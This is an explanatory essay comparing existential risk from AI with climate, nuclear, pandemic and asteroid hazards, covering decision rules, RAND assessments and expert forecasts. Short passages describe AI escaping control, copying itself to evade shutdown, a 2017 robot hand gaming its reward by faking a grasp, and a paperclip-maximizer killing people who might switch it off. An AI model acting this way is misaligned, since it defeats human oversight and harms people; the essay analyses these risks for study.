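# Existential risk from AI compared with other large hazards: does the scale of possible loss call for different decision rules?

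## What is being compared, and what would it mean to weigh it differently?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, grouped this risk with two older hazards, pandemics and nuclear war, in its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. According to the statement, reducing the danger of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks."

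The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No Meta leader had signed by the day of release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Goudarzi (2023), reporting that day for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 names. There were more than 500 by the time TIME published *Dan Hendrycks*, a profile of the Center's director.

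The sentence does not mention climate change, but pandemics and nuclear war appear only as examples, and two people known for their work on climate, the writer Bill McKibben and the climate scientist Alan Robock, signed it. It also contains no method, budget or rule. According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), a newsletter of the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the signatories kept to twenty-two words because they do not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it. A person could sign it whether they thought AI deserved exactly the treatment governments give every other hazard or a treatment of its own.

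People who fear an AI catastrophe describe several routes to it. Someone could use AI to do enormous harm, for instance by designing a weapon. A very capable system could pursue its own aims and escape human control. Or people could gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they permanently lose influence over their own future.

### Existential and global catastrophic risk

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defined a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide. It defined an existential risk much more narrowly, as the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction. Both definitions are now in the U.S. Code, which also gives examples of the threats Congress had in mind: nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid or comet impacts, abrupt and drastic climate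 change, and dangers from emerging technologies.

Philosophers who study the subject define existential risk differently. Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which brought the term into use, applied it to any outcome that would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential." Bostrom contrasted such outcomes with "endurable" disasters, such as a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, which would be extremely horrible but from which humanity could eventually recover. Toby Ord similarly defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential," as quoted in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*.

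Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives cases that an extinction-only definition misses. A nuclear war or pandemic could leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never re-emerging. A totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change could permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. Somebody survives in each case, so these would be global catastrophes at most under the Act, while Bostrom and Ord would call them existential. This difference helps explain why people argue past each other about climate. Pielke, in *Global Existential Risks*, reports with approval that the first US government assessment under the Act did not identify climate change as an existential risk, but under the Act that finding concerns only extinction.

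The wider definition has its own difficulty, because it can be hard to tell whether a loss is permanent. Greaves points out that an observer living just after an AI-assisted takeover could not know for certain that the regime would last. It is also unclear whether an existential catastrophe has to be a distinct event or look catastrophic at the time, two questions that the forum post *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* raises. For example, humans might lose influence gradually, with no specific date on which the catastrophe occurred.

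There is no agreed size for a global catastrophe either. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, the legal scholar Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2022) uses the term for threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. In a passage that Pielke quotes, the US assessors mention a much higher threshold for catastrophic health risks from climate change: the death of a quarter of the population, or about 2 billion people worldwide. Covid-19 had killed an estimated 22 million people when Phillips-Robins was writing, which is enough to meet the first threshold but only about one-ninetieth of the second.

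### How a government weighs an ordinary risk

Floods, unsafe drugs and road crashes do limited damage, and officials can usually measure it. The standard way to evaluate a policy for such hazards is to list its possible outcomes, multiply the value of each by its probability and add up the results. The total is the policy's *expected value*. A one-in-ten chance of preventing 50 deaths has the same expected value, in lives, as the certainty of preventing five. *Cost-benefit analysis* converts the expected benefits into money and compares them with the costs.

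For deaths, the conversion uses the *value of a statistical life*, which economists derive from what people give up for small cuts in their own risk of dying. It is not the price of any particular person. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent, on average, one death among them. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) uses $13.7 million for analyses in 2024 prices and $14.2 million for those in 2025 prices, the latest figure in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

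USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) illustrates the method with an invented railroad crossing where seven people have died in ten years. A $50 million project would improve the track and take the road over or under it. If the project prevents every future death, the yearly safety benefit is 0.7 deaths × $13.7 million, or $9.59 million. Drivers who no longer wait at the gate save time worth another $403,155 a year.

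The benefits arrive over a decade, however, and analysts give a benefit less weight the later it comes. They divide it by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the *discount rate* and *t* the number of years ahead. USDOT sets *r* at 7 percent and counts *t* from 2024. Each year's combined benefit of about $10 million therefore counts as $7.6 million in 2028 but only $4.1 million in 2037. Ten years of discounted benefits total $57.3 million. The construction cost, which falls in 2027, shrinks to $40.8 million. The project passes because its benefits are 1.4 times its costs.

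The choice of discount rate matters most when benefits are far in the future. In November 2023 the White House budget office adopted a default of 2 percent for analyzing regulations, up from 1.7 percent in its draft, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The government withdrew that guidance in January 2025, according to Cordes (2026) in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. At 2 percent the crossing's ratio would be about 1.8 instead of 1.4, which would not change the decision. But if the value of a statistical life stayed at $13.7 million, preventing a death a hundred years from now would count for about $1.9 million at 2 percent and about $15,800 at 7 percent.

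The crossing also has a record of accidents. No such record exists for the end of humanity, and some economists doubt that anyone can find another sound basis for estimating its probability. They call this *deep uncertainty*, or Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, meaning that people can describe the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that for matters such as the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead, "there is no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever." The economists John Kay and Mervyn King take the same view of catastrophic pandemics, nuclear annihilation and "our subjection to robots."

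Phillips-Robins rejects the idea that some risks cannot be given a probability, calling it incoherent for practical policymaking. People who say they cannot put a probability on a terrorist attack on the New York subway still ride it to work, which they would presumably refuse to do if they thought an attack at all likely. Policymakers cannot avoid choosing either, since doing nothing is a choice and amounts to a bet that action is not worthwhile.

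That is right about the bet, but it does not remove deep uncertainty. An observer can infer a probability from almost any choice, but that probability may have no basis. The social theorist Jon Elster imagined pressing a political scientist for the odds that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000. The political scientist would give a figure, but nobody would act on it. Phillips-Robins replies that the remedy for bad estimates is better estimates. This is good advice where better estimates are available, but it is less clear that they are for AI, where experts' probabilities of catastrophe differ widely.

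### Three claims that people run together

Somebody who says that the risk of extinction deserves special weight may mean any of three things.

The most modest claim is that the ordinary rule gives a bigger answer when bigger numbers are put into it. Phillips-Robins makes a similar point, that catastrophes and extinction raise largely the same questions of public policy and "often, only the numbers are different." Suppose a safety measure would lower the chance of everyone's death by one in a million. With 8 billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths prevented, and at $13.7 million each the measure is worth about $110 billion. USDOT used the same method for the crossing. But this calculation extends the dollar figure from Americans to everyone, and from small individual risks to the loss of the whole population, and an economist could object to either step.

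A stronger claim is that extinction is a different kind of loss, which a death count understates. A disaster that killed most people would leave survivors who might rebuild, whereas extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing. On what philosophers call the *total view*, an outcome is better the more wellbeing it contains, including the wellbeing of people who would not otherwise exist, so those missing generations make up most of the loss. Greaves notes that even a tiny reduction in the probability of such a catastrophe could plausibly have very high expected value, but also stresses that the badness of extinction is controversial. It is much less clear what follows on a *person-affecting view*, which holds that an outcome is better or worse only if it is so for particular people. This dispute changes the size of the loss entered into the decision rule but leaves the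 rule itself the same.

The most radical claim is that the decision rule itself should change. On this view, multiplying value by probability may suit crossings but be the wrong procedure when an outcome is irreversible and its probability is unknown. Proposed replacements include versions of the precautionary principle, and maximin, under which a government chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

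An invented case shows how much these approaches can differ. Suppose the safety measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. Under the ordinary rule, the measure fails because it prevents eight expected deaths, worth about $110 million. If an analyst treats extinction as a thousand times worse than the deaths alone, because of the people who would never live, the benefit rises to about $110 billion and the measure passes under the same rule. A government committed to removing every avoidable chance of extinction, however small, would pay the $1 billion without comparing costs and benefits, and would pay $1 trillion for the same reason. But if the measure lowered the chance by one in a million, it would pass under all three approaches. How much the choice of approach matters in practice therefore depends partly on the probabilities.

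Critics of the 2023 statement do not always say which claim they are attacking. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, compare the case for making AI extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal. They observe that if a cost is infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero gives an infinite result, and reasoned debate stops. This is a serious problem for anyone who puts no limit on the loss, but it does not apply to the $110 billion figure above, which is based on a finite loss.

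Their other main argument uses the ordinary rule of multiplying stakes by probability. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, but societies spend relatively little on preventing a strike because one is improbable and money and attention are finite. Richards and colleagues want extinction from AI treated the same way, with some research but not the priority given to climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Their conclusion depends on their judgment that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely. Someone who put the chance at a few percent could accept the rest of the reasoning and reach the opposite conclusion.

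### Who has to prove what

A separate dispute is over who should bear the burden of proof. At the railroad crossing, the people who want to reduce a risk must submit the analysis and defend its assumptions, and USDOT can select a large project only if it finds the benefits reasonably likely to exceed the costs. By contrast, a company that wants to introduce a new drug, and with it a new risk, must show that the drug is safe enough to sell.

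For AI, the burden of proof alone could settle the outcome. If nobody can produce a well-founded probability of catastrophe, a regulator who has to show that one is likely cannot restrict a system, and a developer who has to show that the chance is negligible cannot bring it to market. Phillips-Robins, writing about US agencies, worries that they may take risky actions without considering catastrophe at all, or face demands for "implausibly definite justifications" when they try to prevent one.

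The burden of proof can shift without any change in the decision rule. A government could keep ordinary cost-benefit analysis but require AI companies to supply the evidence. It could also adopt a very cautious rule but require its own officials to show that the danger is real enough for the rule to apply. The government would also have to choose how much proof to require. USDOT rates projects whose benefits *will* exceed their costs above those whose benefits are only *likely* to, and years of accident records can support that distinction. For a hazard that has never occurred, requiring the higher grade would rule out nearly every protective measure, while accepting a bare possibility of harm would justify nearly any measure.

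## How does AI differ from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids?

The US Congress ordered a comparison of these hazards in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency gave the task to RAND, a non-profit research organization. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes over the next 30 years. It reviews published research and makes no forecasts from new data. For each hazard, it examines what could set off a catastrophe, what the catastrophe would do, how good the evidence is, whether the risk is growing, and what people could do to reduce it.

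They sorted the consequences into four kinds. *Mortality* is the rough number of deaths within a few years, on a scale from millions or fewer to billions or more. *Ecosystem instability* is damage to the natural systems that keep the Earth habitable, and *societal instability* is disruption of economies and governments. *Reduced human capability*, an idea they took from the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is the loss of things like bodily health or control over one's surroundings. For the last three, they considered how intense the damage would be, how far it would spread and how long it would last. Counting only deaths would miss a catastrophe in which AI systems took every important decision away from humans without killing anyone.

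### What RAND could estimate

The evidence allowed figures for some hazards but not for others.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km wide, enough for global devastation, every 10 million years or so; one about 300 m wide, enough to devastate a country, every 100,000 years | Good: a geological record of past impacts, and astronomers' observations |
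| Supervolcanoes | A supereruption about every 15,000 years | Good on whether they happen, weaker on their timing and global effects |
| Climate change | Above 90% for more than 2°C of warming this century; under 1% for more than 4°C | Good for temperatures up to 2050, weaker on later decades, tipping points and social effects |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
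| Pandemics | Natural ones are becoming more likely; no figure for engineered ones | Strong for natural pandemics, very thin for laboratory accidents and attacks |
| AI | No usable figure | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modeling |

The figures do not all measure the same thing. Over 30 years, the rates in the table imply about a 1-in-500 chance of a supereruption and a 1-in-330,000 chance of a 3-kilometer impact. These are the chances of the events themselves, not of human extinction. A supereruption throws out at least 1,000 cubic kilometers of material, and its sulfur gases can cool the whole planet. Humans have lived through at least two: Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago and Taupō in New Zealand 26,000 years ago. The climate figures are probabilities of reaching a given temperature, not of a number of deaths.

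The probability of nuclear war is an especially poor guide to the probability of extinction from it. Willis and colleagues found that a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly. They list extinction through ecological damage as a possibility in their summary table, but conclude in their chapter on nuclear war that existing or foreseeable arsenals are unlikely to cause it. Someone who knew the exact probability of a nuclear war would still have to estimate the chance that it would cause extinction, which is much less certain.

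The natural hazards are also easier to analyze because their rates hardly change. Willis and colleagues expected the danger from supervolcanoes to stay constant over the next decade and that from asteroids to stay constant or fall as detection improves. They expected human activity to increase the risks from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They thought the risk from AI would probably grow too, but could not say by how much.

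### Why RAND did not rank the hazards by probability

Willis and colleagues chose not to compare the hazards mainly by the usual method of multiplying probability by consequence, partly because the evidence is thin. AI is new, supereruptions are rare and long past, and scientists understand extreme climate change poorly. Analysts sometimes fill such gaps with structured estimates from experts, but Willis and colleagues thought this would probably fall short for hazards so new or poorly understood.

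They also thought the hazards had too little in common. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, whereas a nuclear war depends on what particular leaders decide. They wrote that a single scale of probability for both would "submerge more information than it would reveal."

They compared the hazards by how far the damage would spread and how good the evidence is. They judged that existing emergency planning could handle many regional, well-understood hazards, such as a small asteroid or stronger hurricanes. For global, poorly understood hazards, they recommended plans that work tolerably well across many possible futures rather than the best plan for any one forecast.

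This is a reasonable way to present the science, but a government with one budget for all six hazards still has to decide which matter most. Willis and colleagues made part of that judgment when they concluded that asteroid impacts and supereruptions are very unlikely, and that deep uncertainty prevents a reliable assessment of the other four.

Willis and colleagues found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take over and disempower humanity within 30 years. They also warned, about their confidence ratings in general, that low confidence does not mean low probability. Because the hazard is so new, researchers would find little direct evidence of it whether the danger was large or small.

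### Speed, recovery and resistance to defenses

An asteroid or a nuclear exchange does most of its direct damage at once, a pandemic spreads over months, and warming builds up over decades. A slow hazard gives governments time to measure the damage and correct their policies. Harm from AI could be fast or slow. Willis and colleagues describe how AI might lead to collapse through harms that accumulate slowly as it is built deeper into critical infrastructure. They also describe a fast catastrophe, in which an AI system wrongly reports an incoming nuclear strike and leads a government to retaliate.

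Some climate damage is irreversible on any timescale that matters to people. Modeling suggests that about 2°C of warming could trigger the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which would not regrow to its present form even if temperatures returned to today's level. AI looks easier to reverse because a company can withdraw a faulty system, but Willis and colleagues point out that operators may not notice the fault. They add that correcting it would probably require retraining, and that some research suggests retraining can hide an error instead of removing it. A system that copied itself and evaded detection would be even harder to shut down. AI is the only one of the six hazards for which they listed no recovery options, because an AI catastrophe could unfold in too many undefined ways.

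AI also differs from most of the other hazards because it might deliberately work around defenses. Asteroids and carbon dioxide do not react to defenses at all. Pathogens can evolve to defeat vaccines, but they do not plan. In nuclear war the danger does come from opponents who plan, which is why some critics fear that the ability to destroy an enemy's missiles on the ground would make war more likely.

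AI training has already produced simple versions of the problem. In a 2017 experiment that Willis and colleagues describe, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grab a ball, rewarding it when a human observer judged that it had succeeded. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to hold the ball. The training rewarded the appearance of success, so this required no intent to deceive. Similarly, if developers reward a system for looking safe, they may get one that only looks safe. Its clean test record would then be weaker evidence of safety than a bridge's record of carrying traffic.

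### Benefits, remedies and Hinton's comparison

Asteroids and supervolcanoes have no benefits, so the only cost of preventing a catastrophe is that of the defenses. Restricting AI would also mean giving up some of its benefits, including help against the other hazards, such as faster vaccine development. Willis and colleagues therefore recommend weighing AI's *net risk*, the danger that remains after counting the benefits and any protective measures. Fossil fuels pose a similar problem because people want the energy they provide. Nuclear weapons are a more unusual case because governments keep them partly in the belief that the threat of nuclear war prevents one.

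The hazards also differ in whether anyone knows what to do about them. NASA has tested one way of deflecting an asteroid. Willis and colleagues found no credible way to prevent supereruptions, only speculative ones such as draining heat from the magma. Governments can make nuclear war less likely by easing tensions and cutting arsenals, and can prepare for pandemics with surveillance and vaccines. For AI, the options include building safer systems, keeping humans in charge of dangerous decisions and pausing development until safety measures exist.

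Soon after leaving Google in 2023 to speak openly about AI, Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that he did not want to play down climate change, but that AI might prove a more urgent threat. His reason was that the remedy for climate change, to stop burning carbon, is easy to state, but it was not at all clear what people should do about AI.

The lack of a known way to prevent an AI catastrophe is a good reason to research AI safety, but a weaker reason to rank AI above climate change. Nobody knows how to stop a supereruption either, and few people consider supervolcanoes the world's most urgent problem. Urgency also depends on how likely the catastrophe is, how soon it could come and how much an extra year of work would help.

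Climate change and AI both have remedies that are easy to state but hard to carry out. Greenhouse gas emissions have kept rising through three decades of climate negotiations because the people who would have to stop burning carbon benefit from burning it. A proposal to stop building more powerful AI faces a similar obstacle. But energy companies can replace fossil fuels with other sources that do the same job, whereas AI developers have no proven method of making AI that is equally powerful and reliably safe.

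### Is the worst of climate change understudied?

Climate change is the hazard for which scientists have debated in most detail how much attention to pay to extreme outcomes. Greenhouse gases trap heat, which changes rainfall, storms, ice and sea level, and those changes affect food, health, economies and politics. Willis and colleagues concluded that none of these effects alone is likely to cause a global catastrophe, but that many disasters together might.

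*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argued that researchers have dangerously neglected the possibility of catastrophic climate change. By its account, the world was heading for between 2.1°C and 3.9°C of warming by 2100. The range would be wide even if future carbon dioxide levels were known, because scientists do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to them. The best estimate of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, is 3°C of warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, with an 18 percent probability of more than 4.5°C. Yet word counts showed that IPCC reports gave warming of 3°C or more less coverage than its likelihood warranted. The paper attributed this partly to the international targets of 1.5°C and 2°C, which directed research toward lower temperatures, and partly to scientists' reluctance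 to sound alarmist.

They gave four reasons to fear a global catastrophe, which they defined as the loss of a quarter of humanity together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply:

- Changes in climate contributed to the fall of earlier societies and to all five of the great mass extinctions.
- Warming could set off other disasters, including wars and epidemics.
- Many smaller stresses could combine until whole systems fail at once. In any given year, the chance that the four largest maize-growing regions suffer losses of more than 10 percent rises from 7 percent at 2°C of warming to 86 percent at 4°C.
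- A damaged climate could prevent humanity from recovering from something else, such as a nuclear war.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophic climate outcomes but denied that scientists were neglecting them. The most extreme emissions scenarios, which many researchers now consider implausible, made up about half of all scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts. Kemp and colleagues also used an implausible scenario, in which the world still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. Their projection that about 2 billion people would live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million today, depends on that scenario.

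Under a more plausible high scenario, Burgess and colleagues expected 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming and damage of roughly 2 to 15 percent of the world economy in 2100. Even in a pessimistic economic scenario, average income in most countries more than doubles by 2100. An income that doubled and then lost 15 percent would still be 1.7 times what it is now.

They also thought that talk of catastrophe does harm. Fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilization in several countries and to China's one-child policy. In a recent international survey, 45 percent of young people said thoughts of climate change harmed their daily lives. In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) similarly worried that the proposed research might make climate change look unsolvable and so discourage people from acting.

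Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, accepted that the emissions in the extreme scenarios look unlikely, but argued that the planet could reach the same temperatures if the climate responded more strongly to emissions than expected or if emissions continued for longer. More importantly, they accused their critics of confusing high warming with catastrophe. A fragile society might collapse at a moderate temperature, and counting emissions scenarios does not measure how much anyone has studied that possibility.

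They seem to be right on this point. Both counts can be accurate, because a paper can use a very hot scenario and still examine only crop yields or heat deaths. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, of which only 189, or 9 percent, discussed more extreme health effects or wider breakdowns involving famine, migration or conflict.

Kemp and colleagues' arithmetic is less persuasive. They divide climate risk into five layers: emissions, the planet's response, the resulting impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. If each layer independently has a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the chance of avoiding it altogether is 0.99^5, or about 95 percent, which leaves roughly a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. But the 99 percent is only an assumption, and at 99.9 percent the chance of catastrophe would be about 0.5 percent.

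The calculation also assumes that a failure in any one layer is enough to kill a quarter of humanity. High emissions, however, would do so only if the later layers also went badly. If all five layers had to fail independently, each with a 1 percent chance, the probability would be 1 in 10 billion. The true probability is presumably between these extremes, since a failure in one layer makes failure in another more likely. It depends heavily on how the layers connect, which Kemp and colleagues want scientists to study.

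The dispute over AI closely resembles the one over catastrophic climate change. People who worry about extinction from AI say that this neglected, high-stakes possibility needs more research because so little is known about it. Their critics reply, as Burgess and colleagues do about climate change, that implausible scenarios already get too much attention and crowd out better-founded concerns, which for AI include biased decisions and invasions of privacy. Some critics in both disputes also fear that talk of catastrophe will lead to rash policies.

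The two sides of the climate debate share far more common ground than the two sides of the AI debate. They accept the same physics, use the same emissions scenarios and can check their forecasts against yearly measurements. When Burgess and colleagues call a scenario implausible, they can compare it with energy statistics. People who call an AI takeover implausible or likely have no comparable benchmark.

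### Sudden and gradual AI catastrophes

The comparison with climate change also depends on the kind of AI catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two kinds in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. The first, a *decisive* catastrophe, is an abrupt event on a huge scale, usually caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. In Nick Bostrom's well-known thought experiment, someone gives such a system the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The system kills everyone, without malice, because humans might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material.

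In an *accumulative* catastrophe, smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock, which a healthier society would have survived, causes an irreversible collapse. This can happen without superintelligence. Kasirzadeh imagines a world in 2040 where AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible and hackers have turned household devices into networks that attack power grids. Surveillance has also eroded trust in government, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these would end civilization alone, but each makes the others harder to handle. For example, a population that no longer believes official announcements will cope worse with a blackout.

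Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of smaller AI harms to greenhouse gas emissions, where each emission seems minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly. If AI risk works the same way, there may be no single event whose probability anyone could estimate, and no particular system to ban. Work on misinformation, cybersecurity and job losses would then reduce existential risk as well as present harm. Kasirzadeh argues that this view could reconcile people who worry about extinction with those who worry about current harms, because the two groups may be looking at different stages of one process.

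The comparison has limits. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, and scientists can measure its concentration precisely. Damage to institutions adds up less reliably, because people reform governments, patch software and retrain for other jobs. There is also no agreed way to measure how close a society is to collapse. The last step, from collapse to *permanent* collapse, is the least certain. Willis and colleagues had low confidence in anyone's understanding of whether humanity would recover from the collapse of civilization, whatever the cause.

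Their own account of AI is nonetheless closer to the accumulative version. They write that AI, unlike an explosion or a virus, has no physical effect of its own and mainly amplifies other dangers, "like pouring gas on a fire." An AI system might help someone design a pathogen, mislead a general or destabilize a market. On this view, AI is partly a separate hazard and partly something that makes the others more likely, so a government that lists AI and pandemics separately has to avoid counting an AI-designed pandemic twice.

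The accumulative version of the risk adds to the decisive one. In Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, a contributor who has also worked on the gradual route expects that AI could disempower humanity either quickly, through a rogue system, or slowly. The two routes need different precautions. Monitoring trends and correcting course, as governments try to do with climate change, would help against slow disempowerment but could come too late for a sudden takeover.

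### RAND's study of extinction from AI

RAND's 2024 assessment has become outdated faster on AI than on the other hazards. In it, Willis and colleagues described the AI systems of their time as narrow, each useful for a single kind of task, but the leading systems now work across many fields and carry out long tasks on their own. Estimates of how often asteroids strike, by contrast, barely change from year to year. The assessment also left open what a very capable AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe.

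In May 2025, Michael Vermeer and colleagues at RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which examined three ways AI might help to kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to do harm). According to The Sociable, they concluded that AI was unlikely at that time to wipe out humanity on its own. AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to do so, connected it to enough critical systems and let it make the decisions. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, Vermeer considers nuclear war and climate change unlikely routes to extinction and pandemics a greater threat. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he called pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than "AI doom."

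Extinction is hard to bring about because even a tiny fraction of humanity is a large number of people. A disaster that killed 99 percent of 8 billion people would be by far the worst in history, but it would leave 80 million survivors. Some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain. To reach that point, a disaster would have to kill more than 99.9999 percent of the population, including people on remote islands and in isolated settlements.

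The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the study starts in the wrong place, because the crucial event is the loss of control. An AI that already ruled the world would not need a single weapon that could kill everyone. It could order some people to kill others, as human rulers have done in past genocides, and take as long as it liked.

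This objection is sound, because a hostile and permanent ruler might never let survivors rebuild, as they can after a single disaster. But it does not show that an AI could gain such control, which is what most of the disagreement is about. The objection also matters less under the wider definition of existential risk, which covers a permanent loss of control whether or not anyone dies.

In their 2024 assessment, Willis and colleagues found little rigorous modeling of AI catastrophe. The 2025 study by Vermeer and colleagues improves on that assessment by working through specific mechanisms and the conditions each would require. But a scenario can show only that a route to extinction is possible or difficult, not how often developers will grant AI systems the access and authority that the route requires. There is no long record of such decisions from which to calculate a rate, so most of the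 numbers that people quote for AI catastrophe are the judgments of experts and forecasters.

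## How far can the probability estimates be trusted?

The best-known probabilities for the large hazards come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Ord estimated the chance that each hazard would cause an existential catastrophe, a term that includes permanent collapse, within about a century. The estimates were 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change, and 1 in 6 for all hazards combined. These are personal judgments, and Ord warned readers not to treat them as objective or precise. Ord wrote that "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude" (quoted in the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*).

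In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, because emissions were well below the worst projections and scientists had narrowed the range of likely warming. He thought nuclear risk had risen with Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. He thought developments in pandemic and AI risk were mixed. Companies were racing to build more powerful AI, for example, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously. Ord gave no new numbers because none of his estimates had changed much relative to how coarsely he had rounded the originals.

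### A survey of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. In late 2023 they put one of three versions of a question about extinction to randomly chosen groups:

| What would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | People asked | Median | Mean |
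|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities.

The question about extinction through loss of control of AI produced a higher median than the question about extinction from AI by any route, although the first outcome is one case of the second and so cannot be more likely. The same happened in a smaller survey in 2022. Naming a specific danger may have made it easier to imagine.

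Wording affected answers even more elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047, but didn't reach 50 percent for every *occupation* until 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, and were much lower when the graduates first saw example odds of rare events.

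Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of this size but could bias the results if worried people were more likely to answer. As an extreme example of selection effects, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard gave a median of about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent from AI researchers on nearly the same question.

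### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

To get more careful answers, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. Participants explained their forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them, with prizes for persuasive arguments. The organizers could not reward forecasters in 2100 for having been right about extinction, so they used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say.

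The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. Hadshar, in a post written with the Institute, sets the superforecasters' medians beside Ord's figures:

| Hazard | Ord: existential catastrophe within a century | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: catastrophe by 2100 |
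|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% | 4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 1% |
| Other natural hazards, such as asteroids | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.05% |

Experts on AI were far more worried about it than the superforecasters. Their medians were 3 percent for extinction and 12 percent for catastrophe.

Months of argument barely changed the participants' probability estimates. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because a wrong forecast would not embarrass them for decades. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

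The two groups seem to disagree mostly about what very capable AI would do, and less about how soon it will arrive. A follow-up survey asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent and the experts' from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The comparison is rough because only 23 experts answered and the follow-up did not specify the cause of extinction.

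The experts were not a random sample either. According to comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which gives existential risk high priority. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

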